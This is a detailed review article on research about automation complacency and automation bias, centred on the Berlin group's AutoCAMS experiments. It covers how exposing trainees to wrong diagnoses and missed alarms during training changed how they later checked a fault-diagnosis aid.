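# Automation failures in training and later complacency in process control

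## The simulated life-support plant and the problem it was used to study

An automated aid is software that detects faults, names their cause or recommends an action, while a person remains responsible for the decision. Examples include car navigation systems and the diagnostic programs that help process plant staff work out why a pressure is falling. Designers add aids to improve performance and reduce the user's workload, and aids often do both. But people tend to check a reliable aid less, because if it is right 99 times in 100, they learn nothing new from 99 of every 100 checks. They then miss the case in which the aid is wrong.

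Engineers and psychologists have known about a general form of this problem for decades. Bainbridge (1983), writing mainly about the process industries, called it an irony that the operator's contribution may become more crucial as the control system becomes more advanced. Plants often automate normal running and leave abnormal conditions to people, who have to step in when the work is hardest.

From 2006 onwards, the psychologist Dietrich Manzey and colleagues at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested one possible remedy for complacency. They exposed trainees to failures of an automated aid during training, then observed whether the trainees checked the aid more carefully afterwards. The experiments used AutoCAMS, a simulated plant in which automatic controllers keep the air in a space cabin breathable and an aid reports and diagnoses faults.

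### Complacency, automation bias and two kinds of error

In this research, complacency means monitoring or checking an automated system too little, given that it is known to be fallible. For example, an AutoCAMS operator is complacent if they know the aid can miss a fault but stop opening the oxygen readings after half an hour without an alarm.

The definition needs a standard for how much checking is enough, and researchers have disagreed about that standard. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, describe the view that complacency can be inferred only when an operator has missed a failure. They find this somewhat circular because it includes the supposed result of complacency in its definition. The alternative is to work out what a careful operator would check and compare real operators with that. The Berlin group did this, so they could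 find an operator complacent during an hour when the aid made no mistakes.

Automation bias means relying on an automated aid's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term in 1996. An AutoCAMS operator shows this bias by accepting the diagnosis "leak in the nitrogen valve" as soon as it appears, without checking it.

Two kinds of error can follow, which *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) links to two different functions of an aid. An omission error is a failure to notice a problem because the aid gave no alarm. For example, an oxygen valve blocks, no warning light comes on, and the oxygen level sinks out of range while the operator attends to something else. A commission error is following wrong advice from the aid. If the valve is blocked but the aid displays a leak, an operator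 who orders a leak repair makes this error and leaves the valve blocked.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, distinguish two ways an operator can make a commission error. The operator may never look at the other evidence, or may look, see that it contradicts the aid, and follow the aid anyway. They regard only the second as a decision bias in the strict sense. Not looking is much closer to complacency, because in both cases the operator's attention is elsewhere. Training operators to open more readings would therefore help those who never look, but might do nothing for those who look and discount what they find.

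### How a fault unfolds in AutoCAMS

The plant has five subsystems, for oxygen, nitrogen (which governs cabin pressure), carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity. Automatic controllers hold each value within a target range, and the operator only has to watch unless something breaks. *Effects of training on short- and long-term skill retention* (Sauer, Hockey and Wastell, 2000) gives the limits for an earlier version of the simulator, such as 19.0 to 20.5 per cent for oxygen and 970 to 1,040 millibars for pressure. The values influence one another. In that earlier version, for example, an inflow of liquid nitrogen also cooled the cabin, so an operator who took over one subsystem by hand could easily upset another. The designers greatly accelerated these processes to fit them into the testing time.

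The later version, AutoCAMS 2.0, can simulate nine malfunctions, all in the oxygen or nitrogen subsystem. A valve can block, leak or stick open, a sensor can fail, or the mixer valve can develop a defect.

1. A master alarm comes on, and a counter starts to show how much time has passed since the fault occurred.
2. Together with the alarm, the aid displays a diagnosis that names one specific cause. Most versions of the aid add a list of suitable actions.
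3. The operator picks a repair order from a maintenance menu and sends it. The order has to match the real cause.
4. The repair takes 60 seconds. During that minute the operator controls the affected subsystem manually, through a separate menu, to keep its values within range.
5. If the order was correct, the warning light turns green and the plant runs by itself again. If it was wrong, the light stays red, and the operator has to go on controlling the subsystem by hand until a correct repair is complete.

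A commission error therefore adds at least a second minute of manual control, and the operator must still find the true cause. Manzey and colleagues trained engineering students for one long session, and those who then worked without any aid sent the right repair order on the first attempt for 87 per cent of faults in their opening block of work. Sauer and colleagues report a similar figure, 84.3 per cent, for the earlier simulator. So when the aid in AutoCAMS gives a wrong diagnosis, the operator usually has the knowledge to do better, but whether they will use it is an open question.

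The operator can check the aid's diagnosis against the plant readings, which include tank levels, gas flows at several points, and a graph for each subsystem that traces the last four minutes. AutoCAMS hides each reading until the operator clicks on the relevant tank, flow meter or graph, then hides it again after 10 seconds. In this research, verification means looking up the readings that would confirm or refute the aid's diagnosis before acting on it. For most faults, this takes two to four particular readings. The most complicated faults have two possible explanations that look alike on the displays, so the operator also has to intervene in the system and see how it responds.

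Having to click to see each reading is awkward for operators, but it is very convenient for researchers because the program records every click with its time. The Berlin group could use this log to compare the readings a participant opened between the alarm and the repair order with the readings required for that fault. Their verification score is the share of the required readings that the participant opened. They could also count how often someone looked at the plant while no alarm was on, which is relevant to omission errors. Other laboratories have used eye-tracking cameras for similar purposes.

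A click in AutoCAMS means that a reading was on the screen, but the person may not have taken it in. Clicking also takes more effort than glancing at a gauge that is always visible, so how often people check readings in AutoCAMS may be a poor guide to how often they would check them at an ordinary panel. This is less of a problem when comparing groups, since everyone in an experiment has to click to see the same readings.

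### The side tasks

Meanwhile, the operator has two other jobs. One is to look up the carbon dioxide value every 60 seconds and enter it in a field on the screen. Manzey and colleagues count an entry as on time only if it falls within five seconds of the full minute. The other is to click on a "communication link" icon as fast as possible whenever it appears. The experimenters describe this to participants as a check of the connection with the spacecraft. The icon appears at random intervals, about twice a minute in AutoCAMS 2.0 and about once a minute in the version that Bahner and colleagues used.

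These chores take up a good part of a session, though they look trivial. A typical 40-minute block in AutoCAMS 2.0 contains six faults, about forty carbon dioxide entries and around eighty appearances of the icon.

Complacency seems to depend on competition for the operator's attention. In a 1993 study by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, as summarised by Merritt and colleagues, participants with several tasks at once grew most complacent when the automation was highly and constantly reliable. When monitoring the automation was their only task, its reliability did not affect their complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed later research and also concluded that complacency occurs under multiple-task load, when manual tasks compete with the automated task for attention.

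According to Merritt and colleagues, complacency persisted when some experimenters moved the automated task to the centre of the display. It appears to depend on how people divide their attention between tasks, not just on which part of the screen they are looking at. The carbon dioxide entry will certainly be late if the operator neglects it, whereas the diagnosis will very probably be right without any checking. Parasuraman and Manzey allow that favouring other tasks in this way may be rational when the aid is highly reliable. That makes complacency harder to train away than carelessness would be, because a trainee who checks more has less time for other necessary work.

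### From a spaceflight simulator to AutoCAMS 2.0

The simulator predates the question about aids. Sauer (1997) describes its beginnings as the "Air Management Task" in *Human Skill Maintenance in Complex Work Environments*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Hull. David Wastell wrote the software, and Robert Hockey supervised the thesis. The simulator models a spacecraft because the European Space Agency, which had a practical interest in how crews would cope with automated systems on long missions, paid for parts of the research.

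Sauer found no existing simulation that suited the purpose. The new one had to keep running while the operator was thinking, as a real plant does, and it had to be credible to real crews. It also had to set several tasks of unequal importance at once. Sauer reasoned that people under strain protect their main task and let other things slip, so an experiment with only one task would miss the strain. The thesis reports three laboratory experiments and three field studies. In the field, four Canadian astronauts used the simulator during a week in a mock space capsule, members of a French expedition used it through eight months in an Antarctic camp, and three cosmonauts used it in a 135-day simulation of a stay on the Mir space station. Performance on the main task rarely suffered across these studies. Some side-task measures, and above all the way operators sampled information, were better indicators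 of strain.

Hockey, Wastell and Sauer published work with the simulator in 1998, calling it the Cabin Air Management System (CAMS). CAMS already had the five coupled subsystems, the one-minute repair and a log of every action, but it had no diagnostic aid. A warning came on when a value left its safe range, and false alarms occurred about once every four minutes. The operator had to work out the cause with only a printed fault-finding guide, and the simulator did not show whether a repair had succeeded.

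Lorenz, Di Nocera and colleagues (2002), in *Automated fault-management in a simulated spaceflight micro-world*, used the simulation to study aids for managing faults. They gave operators one of three levels of support: a computerised fault-finding guide, an aid that displayed a diagnosis and a recovery plan, or an aid that also carried out the plan unless the operator vetoed it. Diagnoses became faster and more accurate, and operators reported less workload. In a tenth of the trials, the support failed completely. To the researchers' surprise, operators used to the middle level then slowed down more than those used to the most automated level, who had apparently used the time they saved to examine the faults themselves.

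Manzey and colleagues are wary of this result because the veto came with a fixed time interval that the other conditions lacked, and because practice effects were strong. This kind of failure also differs from the kinds that matter for complacency, because the operator can see when an aid has stopped giving any help. A wrong diagnosis looks the same as a right one until somebody checks it, and during a missed fault the screen looks the same as it does when the plant is working normally.

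The Berlin group used the same plant and aid to study these less visible kinds of failure. Bahner and colleagues worked with a modified version of the simulator that Lorenz and colleagues had used. The revised simulator, AutoCAMS 2.0, followed in 2008.

### What was known about failures, trust and training

Bahner and colleagues cite 1992 work by John Lee and Neville Moray as evidence that even a single failure can dramatically reduce trust in automation. The experiments in Lee's dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), suggest how this happens. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with three controllers that they could leave on automatic or operate by hand. Lee repeatedly asked them how much they trusted the automation and how confident they were in their own control. A fault affected trust in the trial in which it occurred and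 in several later ones. A statistical model based on trust, self-confidence and each person's standing bias accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variation in how much people used the automatic controllers. In the last of the four experiments, operators monitored automation more often when they did not trust it.

A failure lowers trust, and people monitor automation more closely when they trust it less. If excessive trust underlies both complacency and automation bias, these findings suggest that a few failures during training should reduce both. Bahner and colleagues gave this rationale for their experiments. The reasoning is plausible, but some of its steps are untested. Lee's automation controlled the process directly, whereas an AutoCAMS operator has to decide whether to accept a proposed diagnosis. Lee's results also don't show how long the extra watchfulness would last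 once the automation was working properly again.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that complacency affects novices and experts alike and "cannot be overcome with simple practice", and that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Manzey had already taken part in the first training experiments in Berlin. The earliest, from 2006, found that trainees who had encountered wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly. This finding is compatible with the review if the review's wording is taken literally, because preventing a bias is much harder than reducing it. Simple practice with a working aid is also unlikely to teach trainees to check it, since each correct diagnosis gives them another reason not to.

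Instructions have a different weakness, which shows in the first of two experiments that Manzey and colleagues published in 2012. They divided 56 engineering students into four groups of 14. One group worked without an aid throughout, and the other three each used a different version of the aid, ranging from one that only diagnosed the fault to one that also carried out the whole repair once the operator confirmed it. The aid was always right during training, but the experimenters told its users that it was not perfectly reliable and explicitly warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. For most of the experiment, the warning seemed to work. The users of the aid got almost every fault right, compared with 91 per cent in the unaided group, and they opened on average 93.5 per cent of the readings they needed to check the diagnoses.

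Then the aid displayed one wrong diagnosis, and 18 of its 42 users followed it. Of the 14 people without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly. The error rate did not differ significantly between levels of automation. It was 42.9 per cent when the aid gave only a diagnosis, 50 per cent when it also listed actions, and 35.7 per cent when it carried them out.

Of the 18, seven had skipped some of the necessary readings, as one would expect of complacent operators. More surprisingly, the other 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong. Participants who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had before, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace. Perhaps the warning had led people to check the readings but not to expect that they would find an error. The experiment cannot settle this because it had no comparison group that used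 the aid without the warning.

Unlike a trainee who has only been told that failures happen, one who has seen a convincing message turn out to be false, or found a fault when no alarm had sounded, knows from experience what a check can reveal. To test whether this experience changes later behaviour, an experiment must separate it from the warning. The Berlin group did this by telling two groups of trainees that the aid could fail. The information group then trained with an aid that made no mistakes, and the experience group trained with one that sometimes failed.

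## Wrong diagnoses during training

The first experiment with this design used wrong diagnoses as the failures. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, had 24 people run AutoCAMS with an aid that detected faults, diagnosed them and recommended what to do. In the experience group's training, the aid sometimes named the wrong cause. The experimenters told the information group that the aid might fail, but it was always right during that group's training.

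Both groups then worked with the aid in a test phase. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) reports that in this experiment and those that followed, the aid worked properly for some time and then displayed a wrong diagnosis without warning. The experimenters could therefore observe how thoroughly people checked the aid while it was right, and whether they noticed when it was wrong.

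The abstract describes the training failures as rare but gives no number. In the matching experiment on misses, the aid missed two of ten training faults, so the experience group here may have seen a similar number of wrong diagnoses.

Manzey, Bahner and Hüper had already presented an experiment of this kind at a conference in San Francisco in October 2006, under the title *Misuse of Automated Aids in Process Control*. It was very probably the same experiment. The three authors are the same, and the design and main result match, judging by Bahner and colleagues' summary of the conference paper. When members of the group listed their experiments in 2010 and 2012, they cited only the journal article, which would be odd if the conference paper had reported separate data. None of them says outright that the data are the same, but it is safer to count only one experiment, because counting the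 same one twice would make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

### How the experimenters measured verification

The group analysed the task and listed the plant readings required to test each diagnosis. Participants earned credit towards the verification score only for listed readings they opened after acknowledging the alarm and before sending a repair order. The score runs from 0, for someone who opened none of them in that time, to 1, for someone who opened them all.

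Suppose the aid reports a leak in the oxygen valve, and the list for this diagnosis has four readings: the tank level, the gas flow before the valve, the gas flow after it, and the oxygen graph. A trainee who opens the first three and then orders the repair scores 3/4, or 0.75. Opening the nitrogen tank reading as well would not raise the score because it is not on the list. Opening the oxygen graph after ordering the repair would not count.

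The score weights all listed readings equally, although they often aren't equally useful. Reichenbach and colleagues point out that operators tell similar faults apart by the relation between readings. If a leak shows up as a difference between the two gas flows, a trainee who opens only one of them earns credit for that reading but cannot make the comparison.

The group later changed the list to fix part of this problem. In 2008, Bahner and colleagues counted every reading relevant to a diagnosis, but by 2010, Reichenbach and colleagues counted only those necessary to verify it completely. In the example, the two flows might be enough to settle the question, while the tank level and the graph only add support. A trainee who opened the tank level and both flows would then score 0.75 on the older count and 1.0 on the newer one. A trainee who opened the tank level, the graph and one flow would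 also score 0.75 on the older count, but only 0.5 on the newer one. The newer count better identifies who had enough information to know that the aid was wrong, but average scores from the earlier and later experiments are not directly comparable.

### How much checking is enough

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that researchers need a standard of optimal checking before they can call anyone complacent. An operator with several things to watch can't look at all of them at once, so even one who divides their attention perfectly will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a fault appears. A missed fault therefore does not prove that the operator monitored too little. To show that, a researcher has to work out how often an ideal operator would have looked and find that the real one looked less often.

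Moray and Inagaki also objected to the word "complacency". Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an aviation consultancy article, quotes them as writing that to call behaviour complacent is to blame the operator for failing to detect signals. In 2003, Moray described operators who check less than the optimum as complacent, those who check more as sceptical, and those who check exactly enough as "eutactic".

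The best way to divide attention is hard to work out when tasks compete, because each look at one display takes time from another. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* presents a model for finding it in a flight simulation where one of several tasks is automated. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention, and the strategy with the lowest penalty was the same however reliable the automation was. Applied to data from earlier experiments, the model gave higher penalties to the monitoring of people with constant, highly reliable automation. This counts against the view that people act rationally when they check a reliable aid less, at least in that simulation and with those penalties.

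Whether checking the aid's diagnoses is worthwhile depends heavily on how serious a wrong repair is, as a rough calculation for AutoCAMS shows. Suppose that checking a diagnosis takes 12 seconds and always reveals an error, and that a wrong repair order adds one minute of manual control. Checking every diagnosis then saves time only if the aid is wrong more than one time in five (12/60). But if the operator considers a wrong repair as bad as losing ten minutes, because the crew's air is at stake, checking is worthwhile when the aid is wrong more than one time in fifty (12/600). If the aid is wrong one time in twenty, an operator who skips checks would be sensible on the first assumption and complacent on the second.

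The Berlin group avoided this difficulty by using the simpler standard that the operator should check every diagnosis completely. This standard applies even when a carbon dioxide entry is due at the same moment. A score below 1 therefore shows that the operator's checking was incomplete, but not that they used their time badly, which is what Moray and Inagaki would want to know before calling anyone complacent. The comparison between the two groups is more reliable, because both had the same side tasks and the experimenters scored them against the same lists.

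### More checking and its possible causes

In the test phase, the experience group verified the aid's diagnoses significantly more thoroughly than the information group. Neither the article's abstract nor the research group's later summaries give the two mean scores, so the size of the difference can't be determined from them. According to the abstract, verification was still insufficient, and experiencing failures in training reduces complacency but might not prevent it completely.

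The obvious explanation is that the experience group trusted the aid less, but there are at least two others. Trainees who meet a wrong diagnosis have to find the real cause without the aid's help, so the experience group may also have had more practice at fault-finding. They might have opened more of the right readings later because they knew better where to look. They had also seen a less reliable aid, so they may have expected it to be wrong more often and checked more for that reason. If so, they were responding sensibly to what they had seen, and the information group may have been responding just as sensibly to an aid that had never failed.

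The experiment can't separate these explanations, which have different implications for training. If wrong diagnoses help by lowering trust, showing trainees a convincing one might be enough. If they help by providing practice, trainees would need to work through the fault themselves. And if trainees are adjusting to the failure rate they have seen, they may check less again as correct diagnoses accumulate.

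### Did the training prevent commission errors?

Manzey and colleagues report that about 21 per cent of the participants (five of 24) followed the wrong diagnosis in the test phase. This is a poor guide to how often people make such errors in general, because the rate was about three-quarters in the matching experiment with misses.

The participants who made the error had tended to accept the aid's diagnoses without verifying them properly. This was one of the article's main findings, because researchers at the time assumed that complacency leads to commission errors but had no direct evidence. The abstract calls such errors a possible but not inevitable consequence of complacency. Someone who checks carelessly may still happen to open the one reading that contradicts the aid.

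The training increased checking, and participants who checked more made fewer errors, but these findings do not establish that the training prevented errors. The experimenters controlled which participants experienced failures in training, so they could attribute the difference in checking to the training. But they did not control how thoroughly each participant checked, and those who checked thoroughly may also have understood the plant better or taken the task more seriously. They might have caught the wrong diagnosis for those reasons, so making a less able trainee open more readings would not necessarily help them catch it.

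Thorough checking does not protect everyone either. In the experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 11 students opened every necessary reading and still followed the wrong diagnosis.

A direct test would compare the number of commission errors in the two groups. The abstract and the later summaries do not include a breakdown of the five errors by group, only the claim that the training reduced complacency. Even the exact split would probably settle little. If each group had 12 members, a difference at least as large as four errors in the information group to one in the experience group would arise by chance, in one direction or the other, about 32 per cent of the time. Only a split of five to none would be statistically significant by the usual standard, with a probability of about 4 per cent. If the true error rates were one in three without the experience and one in twelve with it, an experiment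 would need roughly 40 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

The experiment gives good evidence that encountering wrong diagnoses during training made trainees check later diagnoses more. It is plausible that it also made them less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis, but the published summaries don't establish this.

### Checking while the aid was silent

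To notice a fault that the aid has missed, an operator has to check the plant without being prompted by an alarm. Bahner and colleagues therefore also examined how much the trainees checked the plant when the aid displayed no fault message. They report that the experience group checked no more than the information group.

One explanation is that training gave the trainees good reason to doubt the aid's messages but no new reason to doubt its silence. They had seen the aid give false diagnoses, but whenever it was silent, the plant had been working.

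Joachim Meyer makes a similar distinction in research on simple warning systems, using "compliance" for acting on a warning and "reliance" for taking no precautions while the system indicates that all is well. A driver complies with a tyre-pressure light by stopping when it comes on, and relies on it by not checking the tyres while it is off. Several studies suggest that false alarms and misses affect compliance and reliance differently, though researchers disagree about whether the two are fully independent. The trainees in Berlin seem to have become less compliant with the aid's diagnoses without relying any less on its alarms.

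By contrast, Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray had found in 1996, also with a simulated process plant, that distrust of one function of a system spread to others. If that had happened here, a few wrong diagnoses should have made trainees distrust the whole aid and look at the plant more often between alarms too.

Bahner and colleagues are cautious about this finding because it came from an exploratory analysis. The experiment also had only 24 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest increase in checking. Checking the plant between alarms also takes more effort than verifying a diagnosis, because the operator has to do it continuously, alongside the side tasks, with nothing to indicate when a check would be worthwhile. Perhaps the experience group trusted the alarms less but had no time to check more. Training with missed alarms offered a way to test this. If trainees who had met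 misses found time to check more between alarms, lack of time would be a less likely explanation for why those who had met wrong diagnoses did not.

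## Missed alarms during training

Bahner and colleagues tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*. The experiment closely follows the one with wrong diagnoses, except that in training the aid failed by staying silent when the plant had a real fault. Trainees who had experienced these misses later looked at the plant more often between alarms, and far fewer of them overlooked the first fault that the aid missed in the test. They did not check the aid's diagnoses any more thoroughly.

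### Making sure that trainees noticed the misses

The participants were 24 engineering students who had never used AutoCAMS. They attended two four-hour sessions on different days. In the first, they learned to find and repair faults without help, and in the second, they learned to use the aid and then took the test. The experimenters excluded one man who had ignored the instructions for detecting faults, which left 23.

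Training with the aid took three 20-minute units and included ten faults. Both groups received the usual warning. The aid then handled all ten faults correctly for the information group but missed two for the experience group.

Misses are hard to use in training because a trainee who overlooks a missed fault may learn nothing from it, whereas one who orders the wrong repair soon finds out when the warning light stays red. The experimenters therefore asked trainees to write down every fault they noticed and gave them feedback on their records after each unit. Bahner and colleagues describe this routine only for the experience group. If the information group did not follow it, some of the later difference between the groups may come from practice in searching for faults, or from knowing that an experimenter would assess their search.

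The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults, or about one every seven minutes. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth, handled the next two correctly, missed the thirteenth and displayed a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth. The first miss therefore probably came more than an hour into the test.

### Checking between alarms

To measure how closely trainees watched the plant while the aid was silent, the experimenters counted the readings trainees opened in the two minutes before each of the first nine faults. The experience group opened 19.06 readings a minute, about a third more than the information group's 14.43. The difference was only just statistically significant, but it showed no sign of shrinking over the nine faults, although each correct alarm gave trainees another reason to stop checking.

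Lack of time is a poor explanation for why trainees who had seen wrong diagnoses did not check more between alarms, because trainees who had experienced missed alarms fitted in nearly five extra looks a minute in much the same task. They may have neglected the side tasks to do so, but Bahner and colleagues report no results for those tasks.

Even the information group opened a reading about every four seconds, which does not sound inattentive. For diagnoses, the researchers had a list of the readings that a careful operator would open. They had no such standard for quiet periods, so they could show that one group looked less than the other, but not that it looked too little. They also counted all readings alike, so a trainee who opened the oxygen graph ten times would score as high as one who opened ten readings from across the plant.

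### The first miss and the second

When the aid missed a fault, trainees had to notice it themselves and click to switch on the alarm mode. Bahner and colleagues counted an omission error if a trainee had not done this by the time a value passed the outer boundary of its target range.

At the first miss, 80 per cent of the information group made an omission error, against 18.2 per cent of the experience group. With groups this small, the percentages must mean 8 of 10 people and 2 of 11. Under Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, if the training made no difference and the ten errors fell at random among the 21 people, the information group would make eight or more of them about 0.7 per cent of the time. Including results at least as unlikely in the other direction raises the figure to 0.9 per cent.

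The percentages account for only 21 of the 23 participants, and Bahner and colleagues do not explain what happened to the other two. Even if both had behaved in the way that would most weaken the result, the probability would still be only about 4 per cent.

It is harder to tell how the training helped. The experience group opened about a third more readings than the information group, but its error rate was less than a quarter as high. People who noticed the first fault that the aid missed had not checked the plant significantly more beforehand than people who overlooked it, although a moderate link could easily go undetected in a sample this small. The experience group knew that the aid could miss a fault, so they may have chosen more informative readings or taken an odd value more seriously, and this may have mattered more than the number of readings they opened.

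At the second miss, the difference between the groups almost disappeared. The experience group's error rate was again 18.2 per cent, while the information group's had fallen to 22.2 per cent. The latter rate implies 2 of 9 people, so another person was missing from that group's count, again without explanation.

Bahner and colleagues take this as further evidence that failures directly change behaviour, because the information group seems to have learned from one miss in the test what the experience group had learned in training. This is probably right, but the evidence has two gaps. They do not report which faults the aid missed, so the second missed fault may have been easier to spot than the first. The experience group's unchanged error rate is only weak evidence against that explanation, because that group had little room to improve. The analysis of checking also stops at the ninth fault,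 so it cannot show whether the information group looked at the plant more after its first miss.

If operators learn this much from their first miss at work, the training mainly protects them during that miss. The value of this protection depends on how serious the consequences are, and in AutoCAMS they are minor. But if a plant's alarms miss a serious fault once in ten years, most operators will experience their first miss when the consequences are real, and may never experience a second.

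### A wrong diagnosis after two misses

Over the first nine faults, both groups opened about 60 per cent of the readings relevant to the aid's diagnoses. Experiencing missed alarms in training made no detectable difference to this score. But the experiment could have failed to detect a modest benefit, because with 11 or 12 people per group it had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 1.2 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

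When the aid displayed a wrong diagnosis for the last fault, 17 of the 23 participants (74 per cent) followed it, divided almost equally between the groups. By then the information group had worked through two misses and the experience group four, so this comparison cannot show whether meeting two misses is better than meeting none. The verification scores are a better test of the training because they come from the part of the session before the aid had failed.

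Still, surprisingly many people followed the wrong diagnosis even though the aid had missed two faults in roughly the previous half hour. The information group may have learned something from the first miss, but it did not lead most of them to question what the aid displayed.

The six who caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89 per cent of the relevant readings over the first nine faults, while those who followed it had opened 49 per cent. Incomplete checking was also associated with commission errors in the experiment on wrong diagnoses. But about a fifth of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had just opened every reading needed to refute it.

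The overall error rate is much higher than in that earlier experiment, where 5 of 24 people followed the wrong diagnosis. Something other than training must account for much of the difference. Half of the earlier participants had met wrong diagnoses during training and nobody here had, but even if all five errors came from the earlier information group, its error rate would have been only about 40 per cent, assuming the groups were equal in size. The wrong diagnosis may have been harder to refute this time, or people may have been tired after 100 minutes.

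Trainees who made an omission error were no more likely than others to make a commission error. Bahner and colleagues also found no link between how much people checked the plant in quiet periods and how thoroughly they verified diagnoses. They conclude that omission and commission errors are independent. A sample of 23 people is small for that conclusion, because it gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation only if the correlation is about 0.55 or higher.

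Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, compared the harm done by missing and wrong advice more directly. Their participants ran a different process control simulation. A control group worked without an aid throughout. The others had an aid that was perfect for several trials and then, without warning, gave one group no advice and another group wrong advice. Both failures slowed diagnosis and increased workload. Missing advice reduced accuracy somewhat, and wrong advice reduced it much more.

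Wickens and colleagues point out that earlier comparisons of the two kinds of failure did not separate the kind of failure from how much people expected one. The Berlin test has the same problem, since everybody met two misses before the wrong diagnosis. In the information group, the first miss caught out about as many people as the wrong diagnosis did. This seems to conflict with the finding that wrong advice is worse, but losing an aid's advice is probably less dangerous than losing its alarm. An operator who knows there is a fault can start looking for the cause, whereas an AutoCAMS operator facing a miss must first discover that there is a fault.

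### Reliance and compliance

Bahner and colleagues relate their results to Meyer's distinction between compliance with warnings and reliance on their absence. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* stresses that these terms describe only observable behaviour and do not imply that trust causes it.

False alarms and missed alarms give people reason to change their behaviour in different ways. If a smoke detector goes off whenever someone makes toast, people have little reason to believe its alarms, though they can still be reassured when it is silent. If it sometimes fails to go off in a fire, people should still leave when it sounds, but they have good reason to look out for smoke themselves.

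An AutoCAMS operator relies on the aid by not opening the readings between alarms, and complies with it by ordering the repair that fits its diagnosis. A wrong diagnosis differs from a smoke detector's false alarm because the plant really does have a fault, so the operator should respond to the alert but check its explanation. Bahner and colleagues thought it unclear whether findings about simple warning systems would hold for an aid that both raises alarms and diagnoses faults.

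The trainees behaved much as the distinction predicts. During training, the experience group saw eight diagnoses, all correct, and ten faults, two of which set off no alarm. A trainee who took this as a fair sample of the aid's behaviour would expect it to miss two or three of the 14 faults in the test, and it missed two. The trainee's only evidence against its diagnoses would have been the experimenters' general warning. On this view, the trainees learned how reliable each function was, and the training worked because what they learned happened to be true of the test.

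Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, found a similar split with simpler advice. Sixty-eight people monitored drones with the help of a collision avoidance aid. Yamani (2025), a co-author, adds in *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust* that the aid was either always right or right 70 per cent of the time. Two of the less reliable versions had errors that leaned one way, towards false alarms in one and misses in the other. Earlier work had left open whether people react differently to the two errors merely because one is easier to notice, so Jackson and colleagues made them equally noticeable.

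Participants complied more with the aid that tended to miss dangers than with the one that tended to give false alarms, but relied on it less. Their trust ratings fell by similar amounts with both aids. Yamani reports that trust statistically accounted for the effect of errors on compliance but not for their effect on reliance. So people can lose trust in an aid as a whole while changing their behaviour mainly in the kind of situation where it has failed.

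This matters for interpreting the Berlin results. Bahner and colleagues infer that operators can hold different levels of trust in different functions of the same aid. But they measured clicks and errors and report no trust ratings, so their trainees may have come to distrust the whole aid even though they checked more only between alarms. The drone experiment is not a close match, though, because it measured behaviour while the aid was failing, not after training, and its error rate was about 30 per cent, which Yamani himself calls unrealistically high.

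### Whether distrust spreads between functions

In the experiment by Muir and Moray (1996), *Trust in automation. Part II*, distrust of one function of an automatic component spread to another function of the same component, but not to an independent component of the same system or to other systems. Instructors therefore cannot assume that staging whichever failure is easiest will make trainees distrust other components.

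The component was an automatic pump in a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. The pump could fail to deliver the flow the operator requested, or its display could show the wrong flow. Whether the Berlin results conflict with this depends partly on what counts as a component. The AutoCAMS alarm and diagnosis come from the same aid and appear together, which suggests they are two functions of one component. But they do different jobs, and trainees may have thought of them as separate devices.

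Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, repeated the pasteurisation experiment twice in Japan, with mixed results. In the first attempt, which yielded usable data from nine male students, neither kind of error significantly affected trust in the pump's control or in its display, which the students rated separately. Without clear distrust of the faulty function, the attempt could not show whether distrust spreads from one function to the other. In the second, distrust of the display apparently did spread to the control. Ten engineering students rated their trust in the pump's control at an average of 80.8 out of 100 when the display was accurate, but 69.0 when it had random errors.

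A simpler reason for this may be that distrust spreads mainly when people cannot tell which function has failed. After the first attempt, nine of the twelve students reported that they had known about errors, but they could not tell control errors from display errors. If a gauge shows 22 litres a second when the operator asked for 20, either the pump or the gauge could be at fault, and it is reasonable to trust both a little less. The Berlin trainees had much less cause for confusion, because feedback showed them which faults they had overlooked and every diagnosis that appeared was correct.

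Other experiments have found that distrust spreads even between separate aids. Researchers distinguish two strategies, component-specific trust and system-wide trust. Lopez (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, gives the example of a driver whose adaptive cruise control fails. The driver may lose trust only in the cruise control (component-specific) or also in the car's other automated systems (system-wide). Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, had 36 people watch two gauges while they steered a simulated drone. Each gauge had its own aid, and the aids differed in reliability. Participants seemed to combine their experience of both aids into one estimate for the whole system rather than judge each aid separately.

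Austin Jackson's (2026) master's thesis, *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, reports much the same with two automated drones. An unreliable drone made people trust and use a perfectly reliable one less. This is hard to reconcile with Muir and Moray's finding that distrust of one component did not spread to others. Perhaps the difference is that the two gauges did the same job as each other, as did the two drones. When one of two similar devices fails, people naturally suspect the other, whereas an alarm's failure to sound gives little indication of whether the next diagnosis will be right. The participants also had other tasks to do, and keeping one estimate of reliability for both devices is easier than keeping two.

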